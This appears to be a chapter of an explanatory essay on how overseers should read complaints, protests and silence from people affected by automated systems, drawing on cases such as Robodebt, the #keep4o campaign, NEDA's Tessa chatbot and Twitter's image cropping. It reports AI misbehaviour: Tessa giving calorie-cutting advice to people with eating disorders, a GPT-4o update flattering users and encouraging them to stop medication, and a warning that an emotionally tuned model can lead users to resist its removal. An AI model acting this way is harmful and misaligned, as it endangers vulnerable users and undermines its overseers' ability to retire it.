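City governments also miss problems that residents don't report, such as broken boilers and fallen trees. New Yorkers report these through 311, the city's non-emergency service. No automated decision is involved, and calling 311 is far easier than suing, but researchers have been able to estimate who doesn't report.

*Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) compared heating and hot-water complaints from buildings in similar physical condition. In about a fifth of the buildings, tenants' complaints did not match what the building's condition would predict. Neighbourhoods where tenants complained less than expected differed in socioeconomic status, household type and command of English from those where tenants complained more than expected.

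That comparison requires a good measure of each building's true condition. Researchers usually have none, because they rarely learn of a problem unless somebody reports it. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg addressed this problem in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022). Once one person has reported a fallen tree, the city knows it is there, so the speed at which further reports of it arrive indicates how readily people in that area report things.

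For example, suppose that residents report a known problem at random times, on average once every two days in one neighbourhood and once every 20 days in another. If a typical problem lasts ten days, the chance that anyone reports it is about 99 per cent in the first neighbourhood and 39 per cent in the second. The city would never hear about most of the second neighbourhood's problems, and it can work this out from the duplicate reports it receives.

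Another approach combines complaints with inspections. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) trained a model on 9.6 million reports and 1 million inspection ratings across 139 types of incident, according to a summary in *Scaling the Queue* (2026). Where conditions were the same, neighbourhoods reported more if their residents were richer, whiter, older or more likely to have a degree. Worse conditions also led to more reports, so the complaints partly indicated where the problems were. The study compares neighbourhoods, so it cannot identify which residents did not report problems.

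The method based on duplicate reports would not work for most automated decisions, because usually only one household receives the letter cutting its benefit, whereas dozens of people could report the same fallen tree. To estimate reporting rates for these decisions, an overseer would have to inspect a random sample, including decisions nobody had disputed, and find out how many of the people harmed had complained.

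### What turnout in a union vote means

A union spreads the burden of acting across its members and gives them some protection against retaliation. It also speaks for members who have said nothing themselves, so an overseer may want to know how many of them agree with it. It is easy to misread turnout, which is an obvious measure of that agreement.

In April 2026, Hollywood's writers approved their new contract by 4,282 votes to 456, according to the Writers Guild of America's *WGA Ratifies 2026 Minimum Basic Agreement With AMPTP* (2026). Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers’ guild vote in favour of new contract* puts the membership at more than 11,000, so at most 43 per cent voted. Turnout in the actors' vote on their own contract was 19.25 per cent, according to their union's *SAG-AFTRA Members ‘Overwhelmingly Approve’ 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Contract Agreement* (2026).

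Both figures are lower than those of 2023, when both unions had just been on strike, so the writers' earlier votes make a fairer comparison. *WGA Contract Ratified With Overwhelming Approval in Membership Vote* (Fuster, 2020) gives the totals for 2017 and 2020, and TheWrap's *Writers Guild Membership Overwhelmingly Ratifies 3-Year Deal With Hollywood Producers* gives those for 2014. The actors' 2023 result is from World Screen's *SAG-AFTRA Ratifies Contract with Studios*.

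| Contract vote | Votes or turnout | Share voting no | After a strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers, 2014 | 1,193 votes | 1.5% | No |
| Writers, 2017 | 3,647 votes | 0.8% | No |
| Writers, 2020 | 4,155 votes | 2.1% | No |
| Writers, 2023 | 8,525 votes | 1.1% | Yes |
| Writers, 2026 | 4,738 votes | 9.6% | No |
| Actors, 2023 | 38.15% turnout | 21.7% | Yes |
| Actors, 2026 | 19.25% turnout | 8.6% | No |

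More writers voted in 2026 than in any of the three earlier years without a strike. Turnout among the actors halved between 2023 and 2026, but the share of all eligible members who voted no fell much further, from about 8.3 to 1.7 per cent, so the low turnout was not a sign of opposition. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) reports that everyone expected the deal to pass and that a walkout never looked likely, so members had little reason to vote.

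Low turnout is not evidence of approval either. Fewer than 18 per cent of eligible actors voted yes, and nobody can tell from the result what the 81 per cent who didn't vote thought. Among the writers, the number of no votes is better evidence of discontent than the low turnout. It rose from 90 in 2023 to 456 in 2026, even though nearly twice as many people voted in 2023. But members were voting on a whole contract, including pay, health contributions and a term of four years rather than three, so some may have voted no despite liking the AI terms, or yes despite thinking them too weak. The result gave each union authority to sign the contract, but it did not measure support for any one clause.

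### How many people claimed from the Robodebt settlement?

About 125,000 people registered for a share of the second Robodebt settlement, according to The New Daily. They make up about 19 per cent of the 648,000 members of the original class action, but that group includes people who get nothing because the department had worked out their debts from their real income. They are also about 28 per cent of the 450,000 people The New Daily describes as affected, and 33 per cent of the 381,000 from whom the government had collected money on averaged debts.

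The last figure is probably the closest to the number of eligible people, though some people who paid cannot get the fixed payment and some who never paid can still claim.

By any of these counts, most people did not register. Free riding cannot explain this, because the lawyers had already done the shared work and each person had to register to receive their own money. Some people may not have heard about the settlement, or may have assumed they did not qualify. Others had already received their refunds and may not have wanted to deal with Centrelink again. Some had died. The number of registrations would therefore be a poor estimate of how many people Robodebt harmed, and it is not evidence that those who did not register were content with how the government had treated them.

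If only a third of people come forward when the case is over and there is money to collect, an overseer should expect far fewer to come forward at the start, when complaining is risky and may achieve nothing.

### Uber drivers on both sides of a case

Sometimes members of an affected group openly oppose the organisation that claims to speak for them. The FNV, the trade union that had helped to bring the SyRI case, asked the Dutch courts to declare all Uber drivers employees, with pay and conditions set by the taxi industry's collective agreement. A district court in Amsterdam agreed in 2021. When Uber appealed, several drivers joined its side, and the law firm Lexence (2026) represented them separately from the company.

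On 27 January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that these drivers were self-employed. DutchNews.nl's *Uber drivers may or may not be employees, appeal court rules* (2026) reports that the judges relied partly on the drivers' investment in their own cars and their freedom to choose their hours and trips. Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026) reports that the judges also considered the drivers' financial risk and that many worked for several platforms at once. But the judges held that status depends on each driver's circumstances, so some other Uber drivers could still be employees. The FNV said it was considering an appeal to the Supreme Court.

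An Uber director called the verdict "a great victory for drivers", which claims too much. Neither the handful of drivers who volunteered to join Uber's side in the case nor the FNV's decision to sue can show what most drivers want. The court ruled on a legal question and did not measure drivers' opinions.

The case shows that drivers' interests can conflict. A driver who has bought a car and switches between three apps might lose income as an employee with fixed shifts, while one who drives only for Uber might gain sick pay and holidays. An overseer would have missed the first driver by listening only to the FNV, and the second by listening only to Uber's supporters.

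Both drivers might still object to the same software. Worker Info Exchange's case over automated pay, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), is based on data protection law, which covers both employees and the self-employed.

### When people who were not harmed come forward

Complaints can overstate harm as well as understate it. If 1 per cent of the 9,800 unharmed people in Group A complained by mistake, they would add 98 reports to the 60 genuine ones, and most of the reports would be wrong. The Dutch compensation scheme for the childcare benefits scandal shows how hard it can be to separate genuine reports from mistaken ones afterwards.

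The Dutch government at first expected a few thousand victims. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied and officials had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Recognised parents are entitled to at least €30,000, and the average award is about €40,400.

About 14,740 of the recognised parents failed a quick first check and were recognised only after a fuller assessment, when officials had more time and records and listened to the parent's own account. Another 5,286 people gave up after failing the first check, and some of them might have succeeded if they had continued. So the scheme probably missed some victims even among people who applied.

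The compensation scheme may also have recognised many people who were not victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the roughly 44,000 recipients had not been victims. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, 2026) says that NRC based this on seven people closely involved and on internal emails and memos. The disputed cases involve parents whose allowance the tax office had stopped because, it said, they had not answered its letters. Officials running the scheme could not find proof that the tax office had sent the letters, so they believed parents who said they had received none and treated the stopped allowance as a sign of bias. Records of the letters later turned up.

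When the Auditdienst Rijk examined 130 of these parents' files, it found a logged request for information in every one and a logged reminder in 129. This makes it unlikely that the tax office often failed to send letters. But the auditors looked only at parents whose recognition had involved missing letters or replies, so the result cannot be extended to the other recipients. They also did not judge whether any of the 130 parents was a victim.

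Sandra Palmen, the junior minister responsible for the scheme, rejects NRC's figure. She argues in written answers to parliament (Palmen, 2026) that the log shows only that a standard letter went out, not how the parent responded. Some parents had taken their papers to a tax office counter, where staff did not always register them properly. She says that a missing letter was never enough by itself to make someone a victim.

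Some of her other answers support the critics. She finds it implausible that the tax office lost replies on a large scale, and she confirms that before 2024 officials had questioned whether so many letters could have gone missing. Officials recognised about 34,000 parents for at least one year because of institutional bias, but nobody recorded how many of those decisions depended on letters. In its letter of July 2026, the Ministerie van Financiën refused to reassess the files, partly because the government had assured recognised parents that they could keep the money. A substantial number of payments were probably mistaken, but nobody can establish whether the number is 20,000 without a reassessment.

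Even if NRC is right, its report concerns who received compensation after 2020 and does not disprove the original harm. The Council of State's 2019 ruling against the all-or-nothing approach does not depend on anyone's compensation claim, and a parent who received every letter could still have faced a ruinous debt under that approach. NRC's figure would also leave up to 24,000 recipients, several times as many as the government first expected.

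The scheme took a higher risk of error than an overseer needs to. When records were missing, it believed parents because the state had wrongly disbelieved them before, and it promised not to take the money back. An overseer can investigate a complaint before acting on it, so it can listen to unverified claims.

### Speaking for a group and resembling it

"Representative" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A representative sample resembles the whole group in the ways that matter, so an overseer can use it to estimate how common a harm is. A legitimate representative has authority to speak or act for the group, perhaps because its members elected her or a court approved her role. The writers' negotiators had authority to agree a contract even though they were not typical writers. A random survey of 1,000 writers might describe the membership better, but the respondents would not have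 that authority. The 258 drivers who volunteered their data to the Oxford researchers were neither a random sample nor elected representatives.

Some faults can come to light without either kind of representative. Katherine Prygodicz, who led the Robodebt class action, had twice faced demands over a debt of more than A$14,000, over three times the average unlawful debt of about A$4,070. Deanna Amato had almost nothing left to gain from her case by the end. Neither woman was typical, but the department had applied the same averaging method to both and to hundreds of thousands of others. If that method could not lawfully create a debt for one person, it could not do so for the rest.

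The FNV lost on appeal because it had no common fact of this kind. It wanted one answer for every driver, but the court found that the answer depended on how each one worked. An overseer can therefore first ask whether a complaint concerns a rule that applies to everyone or circumstances that vary from person to person. For a general rule, one well-documented case may be enough, however unusual the person who brings it. If circumstances vary, the overseer needs evidence from a wider range of people, including some who have not complained.

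A single case also cannot show how many people a rule has harmed. Even after the government conceded Amato's case, only the government had the records to identify everyone else whose debts had been calculated by averaging.

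## How much should a protest, or its absence, change an overseer's mind?

When people protest about a system, an overseer should ask how likely they would have been to protest if it had been working properly. If they would have protested anyway, she has little new reason to think anything is wrong. When nobody protests, she should ask how likely that would be if the system were harming people, because some groups would stay silent even then. She can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, to estimate roughly how much a protest or its absence should change her mind.

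### Protest and silence in numbers

Imagine 1,000 automated systems, 100 of them faulty, so that an overseer starts with a 10 per cent probability that any one of them is faulty. Affected people protest about 60 per cent of the faulty systems and 10 per cent of the sound ones. That makes 60 protests about faulty systems and 90 about sound ones, so 60 protests out of 150, or 40 per cent, concern a real fault. As a formula:

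probability of a fault after a protest = (0.1 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.4

The protest raises the probability of a fault from 10 to 40 per cent. The system is still more likely to be sound, because sound systems are nine times as common as faulty ones. Of the 850 systems that nobody protests about, 40 are faulty, so silence lowers the probability to about 5 per cent.

People who can hardly organise might protest about only 10 per cent of faulty systems and 2 per cent of sound ones.

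| | Group that organises easily | Group that can hardly organise |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of protest if the system is faulty | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of protest if it is sound | 10% | 2% |
| Probability of a fault after a protest | 40% | About 36% |
| Probability of a fault after silence | About 5% | About 9% |

A protest by either group is nearly equally strong evidence of a fault, because each is five or six times as likely to protest about a faulty system as about a sound one. Silence is much weaker evidence of a sound system when it comes from the group that can hardly organise. That group would stay silent about 90 per cent of faulty systems and 98 per cent of sound ones, so its silence barely changes the overseer's initial view.

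All these figures are invented, and a real overseer would have to estimate them. A group's record helps her estimate the chance of a false alarm, if she can find out how often its past complaints were about systems that turned out to be sound.

### Who would have protested anyway?

*A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) sets out a theory of protest in which false alarms are central. Each person in the model has some private information about whether a policy is working, and a political leader tries to infer this information from the size of a protest. Despite the free-rider problem, some people take part because their presence may affect the leader's decision.

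Whether people protest depends on how much they want the policy changed. Some extremists protest whatever their own information, to push the leader their way. Others stay at home, hoping that she will decide without good information. Moderates who hardly care which policy wins don't think a protest is worth the trouble. Activist moderates care enough to act but would accept the policy if it worked. They protest only when their own information suggests that it doesn't, so only their turnout is informative. The leader subtracts the number of extremists she expected from the total turnout to estimate how many activist moderates protested, and changes the policy if that estimate passes a threshold.

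Suppose a regulator thinks that 200 drivers would join any demonstration against a platform, and that she should act if at least 300 others come. A crowd of 450 would not be enough, because only 250 of them would be others. If no drivers were certain to join, a crowd of 350 would be enough, so the smaller demonstration would be stronger evidence. Her conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 200, which she can only estimate, perhaps from earlier turnouts or from how many people are protesting for the first time.

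In Lohmann's *A Signaling Model of Competitive Political Pressures* (1995), people can act for or against the status quo, and their abstentions also inform the policymaker. But in *Information Aggregation through Costly Political Action* (1994), Lohmann found that protests before a vote can add noise and make a mistaken result more likely.

### When a bigger crowd is no more convincing

In Lohmann's model, a leader can learn something from a crowd, but *Public Protests and Policy Making* (Battaglini, 2017) identifies conditions under which a policymaker learns nothing, however many informed people there are. Whether those conditions hold depends on how far the policymaker and the public disagree about how much proof a change needs, and on how reliable each person's information is.

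To see why, imagine a petition against a platform's software and a regulator who will act only if a great many drivers sign. A driver who has had no trouble reasons that his signature matters only if the petition is one name short of persuading the regulator. In that case, many others have already signed. If they did so because of bad experiences, those experiences outweigh his good one and the software is probably faulty, so he signs too. If every driver reasons like this, they all sign whether or not the software is faulty, and the regulator can learn nothing from the total.

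Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini (2020), in *Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests*, give a version with a finite number of people, which makes the limit easy to calculate. Everyone starts with even odds that the existing policy is wrong. Each person's private information is correct with probability r, and protesting is free. Let T be the probability of a fault at which the policymaker would change the policy, and t the lower probability at which the public would want her to. Protests cannot inform her at all if:

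(1 − T) ÷ T < ((1 − t) ÷ t) × ((1 − r) ÷ r)²

If people want a change once they are 40 per cent sure it is right, and each person's information is correct 60 per cent of the time, a policymaker who has to be more than 60 per cent sure learns nothing from a protest of any size. If each person's information is correct 80 per cent of the time, that limit rises to about 91 per cent. Protests may still be uninformative when the policymaker's threshold is below the limit, but if it is close enough to the public's, her chance of a mistake falls towards zero as the population grows.

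The problem arises because the policymaker cannot commit in advance to how she will respond. If she could commit to changing the policy at a fixed number of signatures, the petition would work like an election, and the result would generally reflect what people know.

People can also get round the limit by comparing their experiences before they act. If 25 people are each right 60 per cent of the time and their experiences are independent, the majority is right about 85 per cent of the time. But they then act as a bloc, so an overseer who receives 25 signatures from such a group should treat them as one well-informed witness rather than 25 separate ones.

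Battaglini and colleagues tested these predictions in a laboratory and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. In both settings, greater conflict made protests less informative, and participants playing policymakers gave them less attention. Sharing information made protests more informative in both settings, but it clearly improved the policymakers' decisions only on Mechanical Turk. Participants playing citizens relied on their own information more than the theory predicts.

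That is mildly encouraging for overseers, since drivers probably don't work out when their signature would be decisive. Most people who sign a petition about an app are likely reporting what happened to them. But the experiments controlled exactly what each participant knew, which no overseer of a real system can do.

### Exaggeration, repetition and corroboration

A group that wants something from the deployer has a reason to protest even if the deployer's software is sound. If the chance of a false alarm in the first example rises from 10 to 40 per cent, a protest raises the overseer's estimate of the probability of a fault only from 10 to about 14 per cent. Bawn's point about sacrifice applies here. Lohmann (1993) reached a similar result in *Information, Access and Contributions* for lobbyists, who have to pay for access to be believed when their interests conflict with those of the policymaker's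 constituents. A protest group can make its sacrifice by giving up working time to collect records that an outsider can check.

Protesters' mixed motives are a reason to check their claims rather than reject them. A driver who wants higher pay may also be right that the software is locking people out by mistake. His interest in pay makes him more likely to protest, but it does not change the records of who lost access and why.

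Overseers can easily overvalue repeated protests. Suppose the probability of a fault is 40 per cent after one protest. If a second group with its own experience of the system then protests independently, and is as likely as the first to protest both when there is a fault and when there isn't, the probability rises to 80 per cent. If the first group marches again and would have done so whether or not there was a fault, the probability stays at 40 per cent, though repeated marches may show how strongly its members feel.

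Even different people seldom decide fully independently whether to protest. In *Strategic Interdependence in Political Movements and Countermovements*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues (2019) changed how many people German activists expected to turn out at two right-wing rallies and the counter-rallies. When they expected more of their own side to come, left-wing activists were keener to join the counter-rally, while right-wing activists were less keen to join the rally. Some people in a crowd are therefore responding to its expected size and not to anything they know about the issue.

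An audit avoids this problem because it does not rely on the protesters' judgement. Suppose an audit finds a fault in 80 per cent of faulty systems and wrongly reports one in 10 per cent of sound systems. If it finds a fault after the first protest, the probability that the system is faulty rises from 40 to 84 per cent. If it finds nothing, the probability falls to 13 per cent, close to the overseer's starting estimate.

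### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

A protest by ChatGPT users was harder for overseers to interpret, because the users were objecting to the loss of a system. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI, which both develops and deploys it, replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Some users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model as an option for paying customers.

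OpenAI later said some of these customers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. On 29 January, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o and said this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 (OpenAI, 2026). The model left ChatGPT on 13 February, although business and education customers could still use it in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help page.

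*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, written in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts, or about ten posts per account. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. Ten of the 381 accounts wrote 28 per cent of those posts, while more than half posted only once. The number of accounts is therefore a better guide to the campaign's size than the number of posts, and the people who posted once in August may be more informative than those who have kept posting since.

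OpenAI measured demand differently, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, or 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The company did not say whether the percentage included free users. If it did, it understates the model's popularity among the paying customers who could choose it.

Just under half of the posts that Wu could interpret made an explicit demand. The shares below are of those posts, and one post could make several demands.

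| Demand | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its changes and answer for them | 46% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 42% |
| Stop altering the model's behaviour or switching users to another | 21% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 20% |
| Give fair notice and an adequate replacement | 12% |
| Preserve the model for the long term | 4% |
| Compensate users | 1% |

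The complaint about switching refers to a practice OpenAI confirmed in September 2025. When a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT could move it to another model, regardless of which model the user had selected. The percentages are rough because Wu used an AI model to sort the posts and has not yet checked how reliably it identified demands.

The campaign has continued since OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that a supporter proposed in October that OpenAI publish GPT-4o's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. Developers can still use some versions through OpenAI's programming interface, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end in January 2027.

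### Harm from withdrawal, or unhealthy dependence?

Many users described a loss they had experienced themselves. Lai found language about attachment to the model in roughly 27 per cent of posts and language about practical reliance on it in 13 per cent. One user who had treated GPT-4o as a creative partner called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes similar reactions in Japanese and English, some from people who missed a companion and others from people who found that the new model contradicted itself.

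Posting on X takes little effort, so these messages are less credible than a long strike. But telling strangers about grieving for a chatbot invites ridicule, and 13 per cent of the posts with demands objected to portrayals of the campaigners as addicted, deluded or fake. Ridicule may also have driven away people with milder views, whose participation would have been the most informative, according to Lohmann.

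OpenAI was also worried about dependence, and in August 2025 it said that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the concern as attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. It estimates that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment. In difficult conversations of this kind, clinicians found 42 per cent fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The New York Times reports that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though people who were already lonely may have used ChatGPT more.

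None of these figures describes the campaigners specifically. The 0.15 per cent is a share of all ChatGPT users, includes some false positives, and depends on OpenAI's own definition of attachment. The clinicians judged the models' answers without examining the users' lives.

The campaign to bring back GPT-4o is good evidence that its sudden withdrawal hurt some people, but much weaker evidence of how many were unhealthily dependent on it. A user who had built her work around the model and a user who had stopped seeing his friends because of it would both have wanted it back. The same person can also suffer both harms, since someone who depends on a model at the expense of friends may be hurt most when it suddenly disappears.

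The campaign was also unlikely to reveal harm that GPT-4o was doing. Someone it had flattered into a bad decision had little reason to join a movement to save it, and might not have noticed the harm. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If so, the model helps to cause the protest, and an overseer should expect a campaign to keep a likeable model whether or not the model is good for its users.

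### From harm to cause and remedy

Campaigners often complained that newer models had lost their empathy. Keeman and Keeman tested this by running GPT-4o and two other OpenAI models through 14 scripted emotional conversations, five times each, and having an AI system score the 2,100 replies out of 10. GPT-4o averaged 8.73 for empathy and GPT-5-mini 8.83, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5-mini was better at detecting a crisis, at 9.20 against 8.41, but slightly worse at avoiding unsafe advice, at 9.28 against 9.70. In one scenario about a child's self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

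Keeman and Keeman concluded that users had mistaken a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy, but their results do not establish this. They tested a small GPT-5 model outside ChatGPT and instructed every model to be warm, which may have hidden a difference that users noticed. They did not ask users what they had missed. Still, the study shows why an overseer should not treat the cause protesters name as established, even if she believes they were hurt.

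A protest can be evidence of harm without identifying its cause. Suppose that, of the 100 harmful systems in the first example, 60 have faulty software and 40 have sound software but harmful management rules. People protest against about 60 per cent of each kind, because the harm feels the same to them. By Bayes' rule, a protest raises the probability of faulty software from 6 to 24 per cent and of harmful rules from 4 to 16 per cent. The overseer is now much more worried, but faulty software is still one and a half times as likely as harmful rules to be the cause. To tell which it is, she needs evidence that would differ between the two, such as a comparison of the software's outputs with the instructions managers gave.

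Choosing a remedy requires still more evidence. Harm from a sudden withdrawal is a good argument for longer notice and help with moving to another model. In August 2025, GPT-4o disappeared for most users on the day its replacement arrived, and in 2026 they had about two weeks' notice. Keeping the model permanently would also preserve whatever it did badly, including any failure to notice a user in crisis. If OpenAI published the weights, people could run GPT-4o without the company's safeguards, and OpenAI could no longer move their sensitive conversations to another model.

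## What should an organisation do when people affected by its system organise?

A deployer can usually check whether its system is at fault, because it holds the records and can run the system again, whereas an outside overseer often has to guess from the protest. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, at first denied a complaint about its chatbot without checking it, then withdrew the chatbot in 2023. When Twitter users complained in 2020 about how the site cropped photographs, the company tested its software again and, after some months, found that the users were partly right.

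### How NEDA answered a complaint about Tessa

Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis built the chatbot, Tessa, to deliver a short course on body image, and the company Cass ran it. The version they tested could only choose from prewritten replies. In 2022 Cass added a feature that generated new answers, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023). Cass said NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA said nobody had told the organisation about it. Futurism notes that Tessa's six-month clinical trial came before the upgrade, so the trial could not show whether the new version was safe.

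On 29 May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, asked the chatbot Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. It soon advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and maintain a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. Many dieters get the same advice, but it can worsen an eating disorder.

Maxwell posted about the conversation on Instagram, and NEDA's head of communications commented, "This is a flat out lie." The Daily Dot's *‘This robot causes harm’* (2023) reports that, by Maxwell's account, the comments disappeared after she sent screenshots. Other people repeated the test, including Alexis Conason, a psychologist, who told Tessa that her therapist had advised her not to lose weight because she had an eating disorder. When she asked how many calories to cut, Tessa gave her the same range. NEDA took the chatbot offline within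 24 hours of receiving Maxwell's screenshots.

It had received warnings before. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorders charity, reported that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with fruit. That wording soon disappeared. Cass said it came from the prewritten script, but the researcher who had led Tessa's design said her team had not written it. Cass also recalled NEDA reporting a bad answer from the new feature in early 2023, though NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said she did not know which incident Cass meant.

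Thompson told Business Insider (*Eating disorder helpline that reportedly planned to fire its human staff*, 2023) that NEDA had seen nothing like Maxwell's messages from earlier users. That may be narrowly true, since Ostroff's screenshots were about snacks and not calorie targets, but Ostroff and Maxwell had both found Tessa giving diet advice to people it was supposed to protect from dieting. Correcting one reply at a time made that pattern easy to miss.

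### How Twitter checked its cropping

In 2018 Twitter began using a model to crop photographs for its feed. The model predicted where people would look first, and the software cropped around the highest-scoring point. In September 2020 a white user posted a picture of himself beside a Black colleague, and the preview showed only him. He swapped their positions, and the preview still showed only him.

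Other users joined in. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how one of them put Barack Obama and Senator Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a long image. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that his red tie was the reason, so the user swapped the men's ties, and McConnell appeared again. This made the tie an unlikely explanation, but one pair of faces could not establish a general bias.

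Twitter replied in *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) that its tests before launch, which used 200 trials for each pair of groups, had found no racial or gender bias. The company admitted that it should have published the tests and promised a more rigorous analysis.

For that analysis, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, randomly paired photographs of celebrities from different groups 10,000 times for each pair of groups and recorded which person the model favoured. An unbiased model would favour each group about half the time. Twitter's model favoured women over men 58 per cent of the time and white people over Black people 54 per cent of the time, according to the company's summary, *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021).

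The users had therefore found a real pattern, though it was weaker than their most striking examples suggested. The small size of the original test helps explain why Twitter had missed it. In 200 trials, chance alone can easily move the result 7 percentage points either way, enough to hide a 4-point bias. In 10,000 trials, chance moves the result by only about 1 point.

The cause was less certain. When the researchers scored each photograph separately instead of joining the two, the preference for white men over Black men reversed. Most of the photographs had dark backgrounds, so lighter skin may have stood out more in the joined image. One user had run 92 trials on a plain white background and found that the model favoured Black faces. This fits the explanation, but Yee and colleagues still called it speculative.

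Twitter decided to let people choose how their own photographs appeared, rather than adjust the model until it favoured each group equally. By May 2021, eight months after the complaints, its mobile apps showed photographs of standard proportions in full, with an accurate preview before posting. That delay was tolerable for badly cropped photographs, but it would be too long for a system giving dangerous health advice.

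### One bad reply or a pattern?

Shen and colleagues distinguish problems that a single example can prove from those that require a comparison. A chatbot for people at risk of eating disorders should never tell someone with an eating disorder how many calories to cut, so a single genuine transcript proves the problem. If an image-cropping model favours a white man in one photo, that proves little, because the model has to leave somebody out.

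A deployer can decide how to respond to the first complaint by considering how many cases it would take to confirm the problem. If one example would be enough, the deployer should try to reproduce the failure that day. If the complaint is about unequal treatment, the deployer needs to compare many cases.

The publicity a complaint attracts is a poor guide to how good the evidence for it is. Some Booking.com users gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category and found that the site turned this into an overall score of 2.5 out of 10. Anyone could check this, but the users had no way to discuss it on the site, and it received little attention. Business owners who suspected Yelp of hiding good reviews could discuss their suspicions on Yelp's own forums. They attracted far more publicity, although they never proved their case.

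### Pooling reports before a strike or lawsuit

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more organised way to find such patterns. Anyone affected by a particular system can report a bad experience. An administrator pools the reports over time and acts if they meet a condition that warrants action. Vaccine regulators already do something similar, but the researchers knew of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

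In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users complained that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking medication. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. The problem affected many kinds of users and was easy to show in a funny or alarming post. A fault that affected only a few people, or took weeks to appear, could have gone unnoticed.

The contents of a report should depend on the harm. A rejected loan applicant might give her age, sex and race and say why she thinks the refusal was unfair. A doctor using AI to write up appointments could attach the software's text and his corrections. A chatbot user could send the transcript. The date and software version are also useful. With the date and version, NEDA could have separated complaints about Tessa's original script from complaints about the 2022 upgrade.

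The deployer, the developer or an outside organisation might run the scheme. A company running its own scheme knows when it changed the software and can correct a fault quickly, but it can also hide what it finds. An outside group has less information and cannot change the system, though it can go to the press or to court.

### When does a group's share of reports become a warning?

Suppose a system has 10,000 users and receives 400 reports, each from a different person. One group makes up 10 per cent of users but sends 25 per cent of the reports.

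| | The group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Reports | 100 | 300 |
| Reports per 100 users | 10 | 3.3 |

The group reports three times as often per head as everyone else. If all the reports are genuine and harmed people are equally likely to report in both groups, the system harms people in the group three times as often.

If harmed people in the group are three times as likely to report as harmed people elsewhere, though, the system harms both equally often.

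The comparison population matters just as much. For a lending system it should be everyone who applied for a loan, not everyone who lives in the area. A group that makes up 10 per cent of a town but 25 per cent of loan applicants would be expected to send about a quarter of the reports.

In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) turn this comparison into a statistical test. They divide a group's share of reports by its share of the population, which gives 2.5 in this example. The ratio is lower than 3 because it compares the group with the average for all users, including the group itself. The administrator chooses a threshold, β, and the test flags the group once there is strong evidence that the true ratio is above β.

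The threshold can allow for some difference in reporting. Suppose the administrator believes that the group sends at most b times as many reports per case of harm as the average. If its share of reports is at least β times its share of users, then:

group's rate of harm ÷ average rate of harm ≥ β ÷ b

With a ratio of 2.5 and b set at 1.25, the system harms the group at least twice as often as average. But b is an assumption that the reports alone cannot confirm.

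Reports arrive one at a time, and an administrator who keeps checking them will eventually see a misleading run. One version of the test deals with this by imagining a gambler who bets that the group's share of reports is above the threshold. If β is 2 and the group makes up 10 per cent of users, the threshold is 20 per cent of reports. With a medium-sized bet, each report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.4, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9. If the group's true share is 20 per cent, the gambler breaks even on average. A very large gain is therefore strong evidence that the share is higher.

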